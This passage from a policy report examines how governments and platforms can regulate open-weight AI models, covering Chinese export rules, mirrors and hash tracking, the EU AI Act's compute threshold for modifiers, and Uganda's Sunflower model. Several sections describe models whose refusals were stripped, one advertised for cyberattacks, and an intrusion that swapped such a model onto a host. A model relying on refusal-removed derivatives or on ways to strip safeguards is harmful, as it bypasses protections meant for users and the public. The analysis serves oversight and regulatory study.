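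An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) and signed by more than 230 companies and organisations defends open weights. It argues that concentrating AI in a few closed services creates single points of failure, while open weights let many more researchers find and repair faults. This argument is reasonable for models in general, though Microsoft and other cloud companies also earn money by hosting open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* objects to a ban on economic grounds. It compares a ban to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars, and predicts that a ban would weaken incentives to innovate and lead other countries to retaliate.

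It is unclear how well a ban on open weights would work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that a country that bans open weights while others allow them would have to block the foreign websites that host them. Tech Policy Press replies that even bad actors might not find it easy to get an outlawed model, because they would need a platform such as Hugging Face or servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach.

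That reply is only partly convincing. A ban would probably stop most American businesses, which rent servers from those companies and want to avoid legal trouble. It would do much less to stop people who already have the files or are willing to find them on a foreign site. These include the people most likely to misuse a dangerous model, so a ban based on a model's origin would be better at reducing commercial dependence on China than at preventing deliberate harm.

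The sovereignty objection is about dependence, which Buytaert argues is a matter of who controls the software, wherever it was made. By that standard, a ministry that runs Qwen on its own server is more independent than one that sends its citizens' questions to a closed model in California. The weights could still contain faults or biases that the ministry fails to notice. A ban based on origin treats a Chinese company's hosted service the same as a copy of its model that the user controls.

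So far the US government has restricted Chinese open-weight models far less than the debate might suggest. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban. It also found that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The government had relied on narrower measures, such as restrictions on government purchasing. Reuters found in September that the government was itself using a model from Alibaba to run a federal website for searching proposed regulations.

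The latest proposal is a disclosure requirement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, but officials had not decided whether to proceed. Airbnb is one such company, and its customer service agent uses Qwen.

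Such a rule would apply to the deployer and have no effect on Alibaba or Moonshot. It might be easier to enforce than a ban, because deployers are in the United States and know which models they bought or downloaded. The rule would have to specify whether modified models still count as Chinese. Thomson Reuters, for example, told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses, and the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

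### China's rules for services

China's existing release-based duties apply to services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers the main public chatbots.

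The measures expressly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If the Hangzhou company only uploads weights to Hugging Face, it does not have to file. If it also runs a chatbot for Chinese users, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot do, it must file for the chatbot, but the filing does not cover who may download the weights abroad.

The rules can still affect foreign users. A developer may train its model to refuse politically sensitive questions so that its chatbot satisfies Chinese regulators, and then publish the same weights. The clinic in Dar es Salaam would receive a model with those refusals. They would not make its answers about drug doses in Swahili more reliable, and Chinese regulators have no particular reason to test those answers.

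A 2024 technical standard also directed companies in China to build public services only on foundation models that had gone through the filing process. This ties a deployer's duties to the status of the underlying model without tracking individual copies. It works because the authorities can inspect the services and maintain the list of approved models. A country without such a list would have to create one or use someone else's.

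### From three tiers to export controls

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for the weights themselves. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would file with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Models that affect national security would normally stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make biological weapons.

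These suggestions came from academics, but the government was also considering restrictions. The Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the talks covered open as well as closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

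On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

The draft uses several measures to decide which models are advanced enough to restrict. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capabilities among the global top ten. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the rule as a restriction on models above 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion parameters, is restricted if size alone is enough, but may well not be if a model must also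 exceed 10²⁶ operations.

What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country. Most of the table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, which Xinhua (2026) published on the day of the announcement. The last row comes from Yuyuan Tantian and applies to models of any size.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the export controls |
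| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the export controls |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the export controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Any route that exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |

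The draft has a prohibited category like Chen's but is less strict about frontier models. Chen wanted a security assessment before anyone published them, whereas the ministry promises a licence almost as soon as the developer applies. As a result, publishing a restricted model worldwide could involve less paperwork than installing it privately for one bank in Nairobi.

Even an automatic licence would require the developer to approach the ministry before publishing. This would give the ministry a record of each release and a procedure it could later make stricter. The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so a future revision could move open releases into the ordinary licensing category.

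One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. On the form, they list the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its purpose. This suits a contract with a known customer, but an open-weight release has no single recipient or destination. The ministry can therefore learn that a developer is about to publish a model, but not that a clinic in Tanzania will later install it.

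Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is sympathetic to the government and wanted to show that China was not closing itself off, but there is some independent evidence that open releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, so the new rules have evidently not stopped the largest open-weight releases.

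### Why Beijing supports open weights

China's government is concerned with control, yet it lets its companies give away their best models. Cheung and Wang explain this mainly by the country's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. AI spending in 2025 came to $350 billion or more at the four biggest American technology companies, but to less than $40 billion at comparable Chinese ones. Open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense.

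Releasing model weights openly also helps China's chipmakers. A company such as Huawei can adapt its processors and software to run an open-weight model well, which reduces the advantage of Nvidia's more established tools. Liang estimates that it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Security concerns also favour open weights. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, without relying on a supplier who could cut them off. A machine learning engineer at Z.ai said that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument is weaker for smaller models, or for a group that needs to run only a few copies.

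Foreign influence is another motive. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The Ministry of Commerce says it supports Global South countries in building AI capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* that President Xi Jinping offered the BRICS countries a Chinese-led open-source community in September. Their joint declaration did not mention it.

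Much of this evidence comes from professors and company founders, so it is better evidence of how people in China justify the policy than of how officials reached it. Companies also have commercial reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, and that open release won attention the company could turn into paying business. However, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max. If companies come to earn more from closed services, the supply of new open-weight models could shrink without any decision by the Chinese government.

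### Who has power over the release

A law passes the test of reach if it binds someone identifiable. China's law passes easily when the Hangzhou company publishes its next model, because China can demand registration, refuse a licence for a restricted technology, or punish the company's managers. The United States has comparable power over Amazon or Meta. It has little over the Hangzhou company, but can act through American businesses that the company's users rely on, including Hugging Face and the large cloud providers.

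Tanzania has neither kind of power. It can pass a law that binds foreign releasers, but the law may be hard to enforce against the Hangzhou company, which may have no office, assets or paying customers there. Its regulator also has no formal role in decisions by Beijing or Washington that affect Tanzanian users. If Washington ordered Chinese models removed from Hugging Face with American businesses in mind, developers in Dar es Salaam would lose their usual download page too. They might turn to a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope, unless Beijing had tightened its licences.

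The two governments' interests will sometimes coincide with Tanzania's. A Chinese ban on releasing models that write malicious code would protect Tanzanian hospitals along with Chinese ones. But neither the Chinese draft nor the American proposals require anyone to consider whether a model is safe for Tanzanian patients, or what Tanzanian clinics would lose if new versions stopped coming.

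## Following copies of a model across mirrors, re-uploads and private servers

A government can order the Hangzhou company to close the page where it published its weights. But the software firm in Dar es Salaam may already have downloaded its copy from another page, under a different model name and in a different file format. How much a regulator can learn about that copy depends on how it reached the firm.

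### The routes away from the releaser's page

The simplest mirror is a community re-upload. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can download a model and upload it again under their own name, as a backup or for convenience. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page, for example, gathers Microsoft's VibeVoice speech models from several places so that the studio's software can fetch them from one address.

Many uploaders compress the model first. Hugging Face (2026) attributed 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent developers, up from 17% before 2022. It said that individuals and small groups mostly compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. A firm with one ordinary computer may well use a volunteer's version without ever visiting the original developer's page.

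Chinese developers often publish models on both Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, so a model removed from one can remain on the other.

Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't need a platform to host the files. Each person who downloads a model through BitTorrent also sends pieces of it to others, and the model stays available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA model this way, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. Mistral officially released its first model through BitTorrent that September.

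Large cloud companies keep copies of popular open-weight models in catalogues, and customers run them on rented servers. Companies that sell managed hosting, such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, are often called inference companies, and they also work from their own copies. These copies remain when the releaser deletes the original.

Finally, people can carry the files on portable drives. A drive that reads 100 megabytes per second can copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B to a server in two and a quarter hours, while a slow connection would take days. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model fits on a cheap memory stick.

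| Route | Whom a law could bind | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload to a public platform | The platform, and the uploader if someone can identify them | Page, account name, date, file hashes, download count |
| Compressed build for a laptop or phone | The same, plus the maker of any app that includes it | The same, often with a link to the original model |
| ModelScope | Alibaba, mainly under Chinese law | Similar, but with the account data in China |
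| Peer-to-peer sharing | Individual sharers, and any site that lists the link | Internet addresses of those connected at the time |
| Cloud catalogue | The cloud company and its customer | Contract, invoices, location of the server |
| Inference company | The company, any reseller and the customer | Accounts, payments and volume of use; the requests themselves only if the company logs them |
| Offline transfer | Whoever hands over or sells the copy | Usually nothing, unless there is a contract |

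### What the law asks of re-uploaders and hosts

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts most of these routes as ways to place a model on the EU market, including supplying a physical copy and installing the model on a customer's own servers. But someone who re-uploads the Hangzhou company's weights a week later does not become the model's provider, because they did not develop it and were not the first to supply it there. The AI Act's duties for distributors apply to AI systems, and Chapter V has none for distributors of models. A volunteer who only compresses the model would not normally become a provider either, because compression takes very little computing.

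Licences give the releaser slightly more control. The MIT and Apache licences, two of the most common, let anyone pass on the files as long as they include the licence text and copyright notice. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports an audit by Jewitt and colleagues, which found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label on Hugging Face lacked the required licence text. Only 5.75% of applications kept the proper notices for the models they used. Platform conventions explain part of this. Hugging Face mainly asks uploaders for a label, whereas programmers on GitHub expect to see a licence file, and 74.2% of applications there complied.

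An uploader who leaves out the license text may have no valid permission to share the model, and the releaser could ask the platform to remove the copy on copyright grounds, although courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. The releaser has no such complaint against an uploader who includes the text, even if the copy is dangerous. A releaser that wants the EU's open-source exemption must also allow redistribution, and so gives up the right to forbid mirrors.

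The AI Act does not treat hosting platforms as providers, but they have duties under more general laws. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must give people a way to report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and fails to act quickly. A set of weights would count as illegal content only if another law forbids it.

In practice the platform's own rules matter more. According to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Large American companies are also buying these platforms. Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia bought Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that Stripe, a payments company, had bought OpenRouter, which connects customers to dozens of inference companies, for more than $7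 billion. The US government could press either owner far more easily than the Tanzanian government could.

### Finding exact copies with file hashes

A hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, lets a regulator recognise a copy whatever the uploader has named it. The larger VibeVoice speech model, for example, has ten weight files totalling 17.6 gigabytes, and matching a suspected copy would take four steps.

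1. Obtain the ten original files from a source that everyone trusts, ideally the releaser's page on the day of release.
2. Run each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Ten codes now stand for the whole model.
3. Get the codes for the suspected copy. Hugging Face displays them for large files, so the regulator often need not download anything.
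4. Compare the two lists. If all ten codes match, the files are identical down to the last bit. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

Regulators can easily neglect the first step, saving the codes. Once a releaser has deleted its page, a regulator who did not save them must rely on someone else's record.

Hash matching fails as soon as anyone changes the files, because changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. If an uploader splits the same weights into eight files instead of ten, none of the hashes match, although the model behaves as before. Compression changes the weights themselves. A weight of 0.237 might become 0.25, because a 4-bit format can distinguish only 16 values within each group of weights. *VibeVoice CoreAI*, an Apple-computer version of Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter speech model, has been compressed and converted to a different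 file format, so its hashes don't match those of Microsoft's files.

AEmotion Studio's software can compress the larger model while loading it, which cuts the memory needed to about 8 gigabytes. The files on the disk don't change, so they would still match the originals even though the computer is running a compressed model.

A regulator can extend the method a little by hashing each block of weights separately, instead of each file. This would still identify a model that someone had only split into files differently. The regulator could also make the most popular compressed versions itself, with the same tools and settings as the volunteers, and add their hashes to the list. Neither technique would identify a fine-tuned model or an unusual compression.

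When hashes no longer match, investigators have to look for resemblance between models. If they have the files, they can compare statistical patterns in the weights, which compression changes only slightly. If they only have a chat window, they have to ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. These tests give a probability that the models share an origin, whereas a hash gives a plain yes or no.

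All of this also requires finding the copy. A regulator can scan public pages from an office, but has to visit the clinic or get its cooperation to hash the files on its computer.

### What stayed online after a withdrawal

Microsoft's withdrawal of a speech model in 2025 is unusually well documented. VibeVoice-TTS turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers, and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025, according to the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). On 5 September the company announced that it had removed the code because people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The page still links to the weights of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version, but Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft also deleted the larger version's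 page.

Microsoft had offered the larger version for less than two weeks. An outside user had uploaded a full copy by 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. In May 2026, eight months later, AEmotion Studio was still offering the weights from that copy, along with the missing code, which other volunteers had restored. The conversion for Apple computers appeared around June. AEmotion Studio says Microsoft's MIT licence still covers the files, and the licence has no clause for revoking permission. A releaser can put stricter terms on its next version, but people who already have the old one can keep sharing it under the old terms.

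Not all of Microsoft's safeguards survived the copying. AEmotion Studio lists a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and request logging, and says all three are built into the weights. But logging cannot be built into the weights, because it happens on the server that runs the model.

The withdrawal probably reduced casual misuse, since newcomers could no longer try the model in a browser or get the larger version from Microsoft, but it did not stop anyone willing to search for a few minutes. An unsigned post, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, describes a similar outcome for a Microsoft image model in July 2026. The official pages returned errors, while compressed versions from other uploaders remained. The post is weaker evidence than the two VibeVoice pages, which come from the people who removed and restored the files.

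Removal by a platform can be just as incomplete. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed its refusals and advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that similar models were still available, including others from the same uploader. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others.

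This is difficult partly because the policy depends on what a model is for. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely makes a model answer questions, and people do use such models for legitimate research. But a platform can then treat two files with almost the same abilities differently because one uploader wrote a more careful description. A platform could at least use hashes to block exact copies of anything it has already removed.

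### What a recall could achieve

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission its strongest power over a model, which is to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. The text does not limit this power to models with systemic risk, so it could in principle apply to a small open-weight model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

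The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers, and recalling it means getting it back from existing users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that runs a closed model can do both by switching off its servers. Whoever releases an open-weight model can only partly withdraw it and cannot recall it.

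If the Commission asked the Hangzhou company to withdraw its model a year after release, the company could close its official page and its own hosted service. New users following the usual link would get an error, and so would any software that downloads the model from that page each time it starts. Cloud companies with large European businesses would probably drop the model from their catalogues, though Article 93 addresses only providers and does not require cloud companies to do so. Hugging Face might agree to remove exact copies if the Commission gave it a list of hashes. That list would not include the compressed builds, which many people with small computers use, unless someone had tracked them down.

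The request would change nothing at the clinic in Dar es Salaam, which might never hear of it. Because the Commission's authority covers the EU market, the company could comply by blocking only visitors from the EU, and Tanzanians could still download the model.

The Commission seems to regard these measures as a last resort. Cornelißen quotes its spokesman as reserving them for "extreme cases", in comments about incidents involving closed models. If an open-weight model has a serious fault, publishing a corrected version and a warning that lists the affected files by hash might do more good than deletion. The Tanzanian regulator could pass the warning on to clinics, and the firm could check its own files against the list.

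### Models hidden behind a hosted service

People who use a model through someone else's servers never receive a file, so they have nothing to hash and no licence or model card to read. They depend on the seller to tell them which model they are using.

On 19 March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, to more than a million daily users. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new model from Cursor and named no other developer. Within hours, according to Yuskeselieva, an independent developer noticed a reference to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in data returned by Cursor's servers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. In both accounts, the discovery came from outside Cursor. One of Cursor's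 founders then admitted that leaving out Kimi had been "a miss".

Cursor later confirmed the connection in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month. The report says the company compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, how well they tracked a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's own software. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it further, first on a large collection of code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's weights.

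Moonshot did not object, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, the inference company. Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor all knew what the product contained, but customers did not. A clause in Kimi's licence might have required Cursor to tell them. A user quoted it in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor had met its obligations. The clause would not apply to a small company, so a Tanzanian start-up could sell a medicines assistant based on Kimi K2.5 without naming the model.

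The discovery also depended on luck. Before launch, Cursor could have removed the reference that identified Kimi. Comparing benchmark scores would not have identified it, because Cursor's extra training had changed the model's results.

Intermediaries can make models harder to track. Yuskeselieva puts OpenRouter's traffic at over 30 trillion tokens a month for more than five million users, who can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code. A regulator who identified the model behind a health app in March could not assume that the app still used it in April.

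Even a customer who knows the model's name has to trust the host to run the right copy. In November 2026 an intruder on the servers of Prime Intellect, an American inference company, replaced a DeepSeek model with a public version altered to remove its refusals. The replacement answered customers for a little over two days. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that the altered model scored as well as the original on two capability tests but refused almost nothing, so a customer who checked only the quality of the answers would have noticed no difference. Checking the hashes of the files on the server could have exposed the swap, but only the host could have run that check.

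Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review its outputs. The company could not review them itself because it keeps no logs of requests. This protects a clinic's patients from having their questions stored abroad, but a health regulator investigating a harmful answer would have to get the record from the clinic.

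## Deciding when a modified model carries new duties

The model that an intruder installed on Prime Intellect's servers was a derivative, a DeepSeek model that someone had altered and published. Under the EU AI Act, a person who alters a model can become the provider of the new version and take on duties for it. The European Commission judges whether they have become the provider mainly by how much computing the alteration took, but many important alterations take very little.

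### What each kind of modification changes

| Method | What changes | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Hours to weeks on several data-centre processors |
| LoRA adapter | Nothing in the original; the developer adds a small set of new weights | Hours, often on one processor |
| Merging | Every weight, through averaging or similar arithmetic on two or more models | Minutes to hours, with no training |
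| Compression | The precision of the weights | Minutes to hours, usually with no training |
| Distillation | The weights of the smaller model, not those of the larger one it imitates | Producing the larger model's answers, then training the smaller model on them |

Continued pretraining is fine-tuning a model on a large body of ordinary text, for example to teach it a language. It needs several times as much memory as running the model.

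LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids much of that expense. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, for example, holds 25 million weights. The developer leaves these fixed, trains two smaller tables, one of 5,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 5,000, and adds their product to the original. This means training only 160,000 numbers, about 0.6% as many. The method saves more memory than computation because all the training text still has to pass through the whole model. The developer can publish the small tables, called an adapter, as a file that works only with the original model, or add their product permanently to the model's weights.

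Distillation can produce a model that derives from two others. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1, so these versions started with another company's weights but learned much of their behaviour from R1.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission set out a test in its guidelines. In principle, modifiers become providers if they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

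For full fine-tuning, the threshold depends only on the amount of training text. The number of parameters doesn't change, so it cancels out of the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. A modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the threshold is 12 trillion, whether the model has 600 million parameters or 32 billion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

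The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. If Alibaba retrains one of its own models, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage, and Alibaba's existing duties continue. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, since the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that this may depend on who controls the weights.

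A modifier who does not know the original training compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

These are normally the lowest values the true limit could have, so a modifier who lacks the information faces a stricter test. A releaser can prevent this by publishing the number of parameters and training tokens.

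The new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption would presumably remove the documentation and representative requirements, as it does for other providers. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

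Few modifiers are likely to owe these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines call the rule forward-looking, since modifiers may use more computing power in future. A company such as Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, is more likely to become a provider than a small firm in East Africa.

### How far Sunflower is from the line

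Sunbird AI, a non-profit organisation in Uganda, makes a language model called Sunflower for the country's 40 or so languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for the model with a question in Acholi about how to apply for a passport. ChatGPT misread it as a question about the distance between two places, while Sunflower explained where to apply.

Sunbird built two models on Alibaba's Qwen3, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B*, the smaller one comes from Qwen3-14B and has 15 billion parameters when rounded. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 series on 36 trillion tokens.

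Much of the text that Sunbird needed was not on the web. The team scanned out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. It added dictionaries, proverbs, Bible translations in 28 languages and whatever web text it could find. This came to about a billion characters, which the team cut to 750 million by removing duplicates and unnecessary detail. It then trained the smaller model in four stages:

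1. Continued pretraining took the model once through the 750 million characters, in about six hours on four Nvidia H200 processors.
2. Instruction tuning used about 3,000 examples of requests and good responses, with a LoRA adapter of rank 16, the size in the example above.
3. Preference training showed the model pairs of better and worse answers, to reduce invented facts and endless repetition.
4. A later round of reinforcement learning, included in the current release, aimed at more accurate and consistent answers.

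The Commission lets modifiers estimate their compute by multiplying the number of processors by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each processor and the share of that speed used. For the first stage, this gives 4 × 21,600 × 989 trillion × 50%, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The peak speed and the 50% share are the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak speed as the H200.

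| | FLOP | Share of the one-third limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Qwen3-14B (6 × 15 billion × 36 trillion) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 300% |
| One-third limit | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fallback limit, if Sunbird could not estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10²² | 3% |
| Sunflower's continued pretraining | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.004% |

Sunbird would have needed about 25,000 times as much computing to become a provider, which would have taken its four processors 17 years. It was also far below the limit when measured by text. Sunbird used at most 750 million tokens, counting every character as a separate token, and the limit is 12 trillion. Sunbird has not published the compute for the later reinforcement learning, but no plausible amount would have been enough to reach the limit.

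For the languages Sunbird serves, such as Acholi and Rutooro, the limit of 12 trillion tokens is practically unreachable. A team that searched libraries and radio archives found only a billion characters. A developer could reach the limit only by repeating the text many times, generating more by machine or adding other languages.

### Whether Sunflower is on the EU market

Sunbird is not a provider under Chapter V because its modification is too small. Whether Sunflower is on the EU market is a separate question that would matter if Sunbird made a much larger modification or sold a product in Europe.

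Sunbird published the model on Hugging Face under the Apache licence and does not appear to have excluded the EU. Like the Hangzhou company's upload, the release would normally count as placing a model on the EU market.

It is unclear whether Sunbird supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act requires. Sunbird AI is listed on Hugging Face as a non-profit, and the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work. But Sunbird also offers Sunflower through an API for production use, so its non-profit status probably does not settle the question. Sunflower may well be on the EU market as a modified Qwen3-14B for which Sunbird has no duties as a model provider. Alibaba's duties for Qwen3-14B do not include describing Sunbird's changes.

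The Act's rules for AI systems also create duties, and these do not depend on compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of a system and the provider of the model inside it can be different parties, each with its own obligations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system can also move into a higher risk category when someone applies it to a new purpose. A company that built Sunflower into a tool for screening job applicants in Belgium would have duties for that tool once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, even if it had not changed the model's weights. A clinic in Kampala would have such duties only if Ugandan law imposed them.

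### Large changes for very little computing

Sunflower is good evidence that compute is a poor measure of change. Akera and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter version with the original model, Qwen3-32B, on translation between English and 31 Ugandan languages. The average BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 2.85 to 14.38. The score on a test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili rose from 28.2% to 41.7%. The continued pretraining behind these gains took about one sixty-thousandth of the compute that Alibaba used to train the original.

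A model that could barely translate these languages became better at it, on average, than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This looks like a significant change in capabilities, and the Commission's own principle is that such a change makes the modifier a provider. Under the compute indicator, however, the modifier would not be a provider. The Commission could depart from that result in a particular case, since compute is only an indicator, but it has told developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

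Modifications that remove safeguards are harder to accept. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its refusals have appeared since its release, and that making them takes little expertise or money. Stokel-Walker's count of more than 6,500 such models on Hugging Face, across all developers, makes this plausible. These versions keep most of the original's abilities and answer requests that it would decline. Because removing refusals takes so little computing, the people who do it would not become providers under the one-third rule.

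Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, even when the data is harmless, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues. Sunbird had volunteers test Sunflower for safety and bias, and added training examples to correct the problems they reported. Its published scores cover translation and general knowledge, so they do not show whether Qwen 3's refusals survived, or whether they work as well in Rutooro as in English. People will ask Sunflower questions where safety matters, and one of Akera and colleagues' sample prompts, in Rutooro, asks what to do for a child with a fever.

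The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the grounds that the provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change that risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider should consider the smaller, more predictable modifications before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

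Testing at that point makes sense because one developer's tests can cover the likely effects of thousands of cheap modifications. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. EU law does not require such testing for a model the size of Qwen3-14B, either from Alibaba or from the person who removes the model's refusals.

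Some critics want a measure other than compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that the compute threshold may miss modifications that greatly change a model's behaviour and risks. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, including compute and the amount of data.

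Whether a comparison detects missing refusals depends on what is compared. The altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect scored as well as the original on two capability tests, so a capability profile might have shown no change. Comparing the two models' answers to a set of dangerous requests would have exposed the missing refusals immediately. A person who deliberately removes refusals is unlikely to volunteer to run that comparison, but a platform or regulator could run it for the most popular derivatives, since it requires only the model files.

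### Several modifiers in a row

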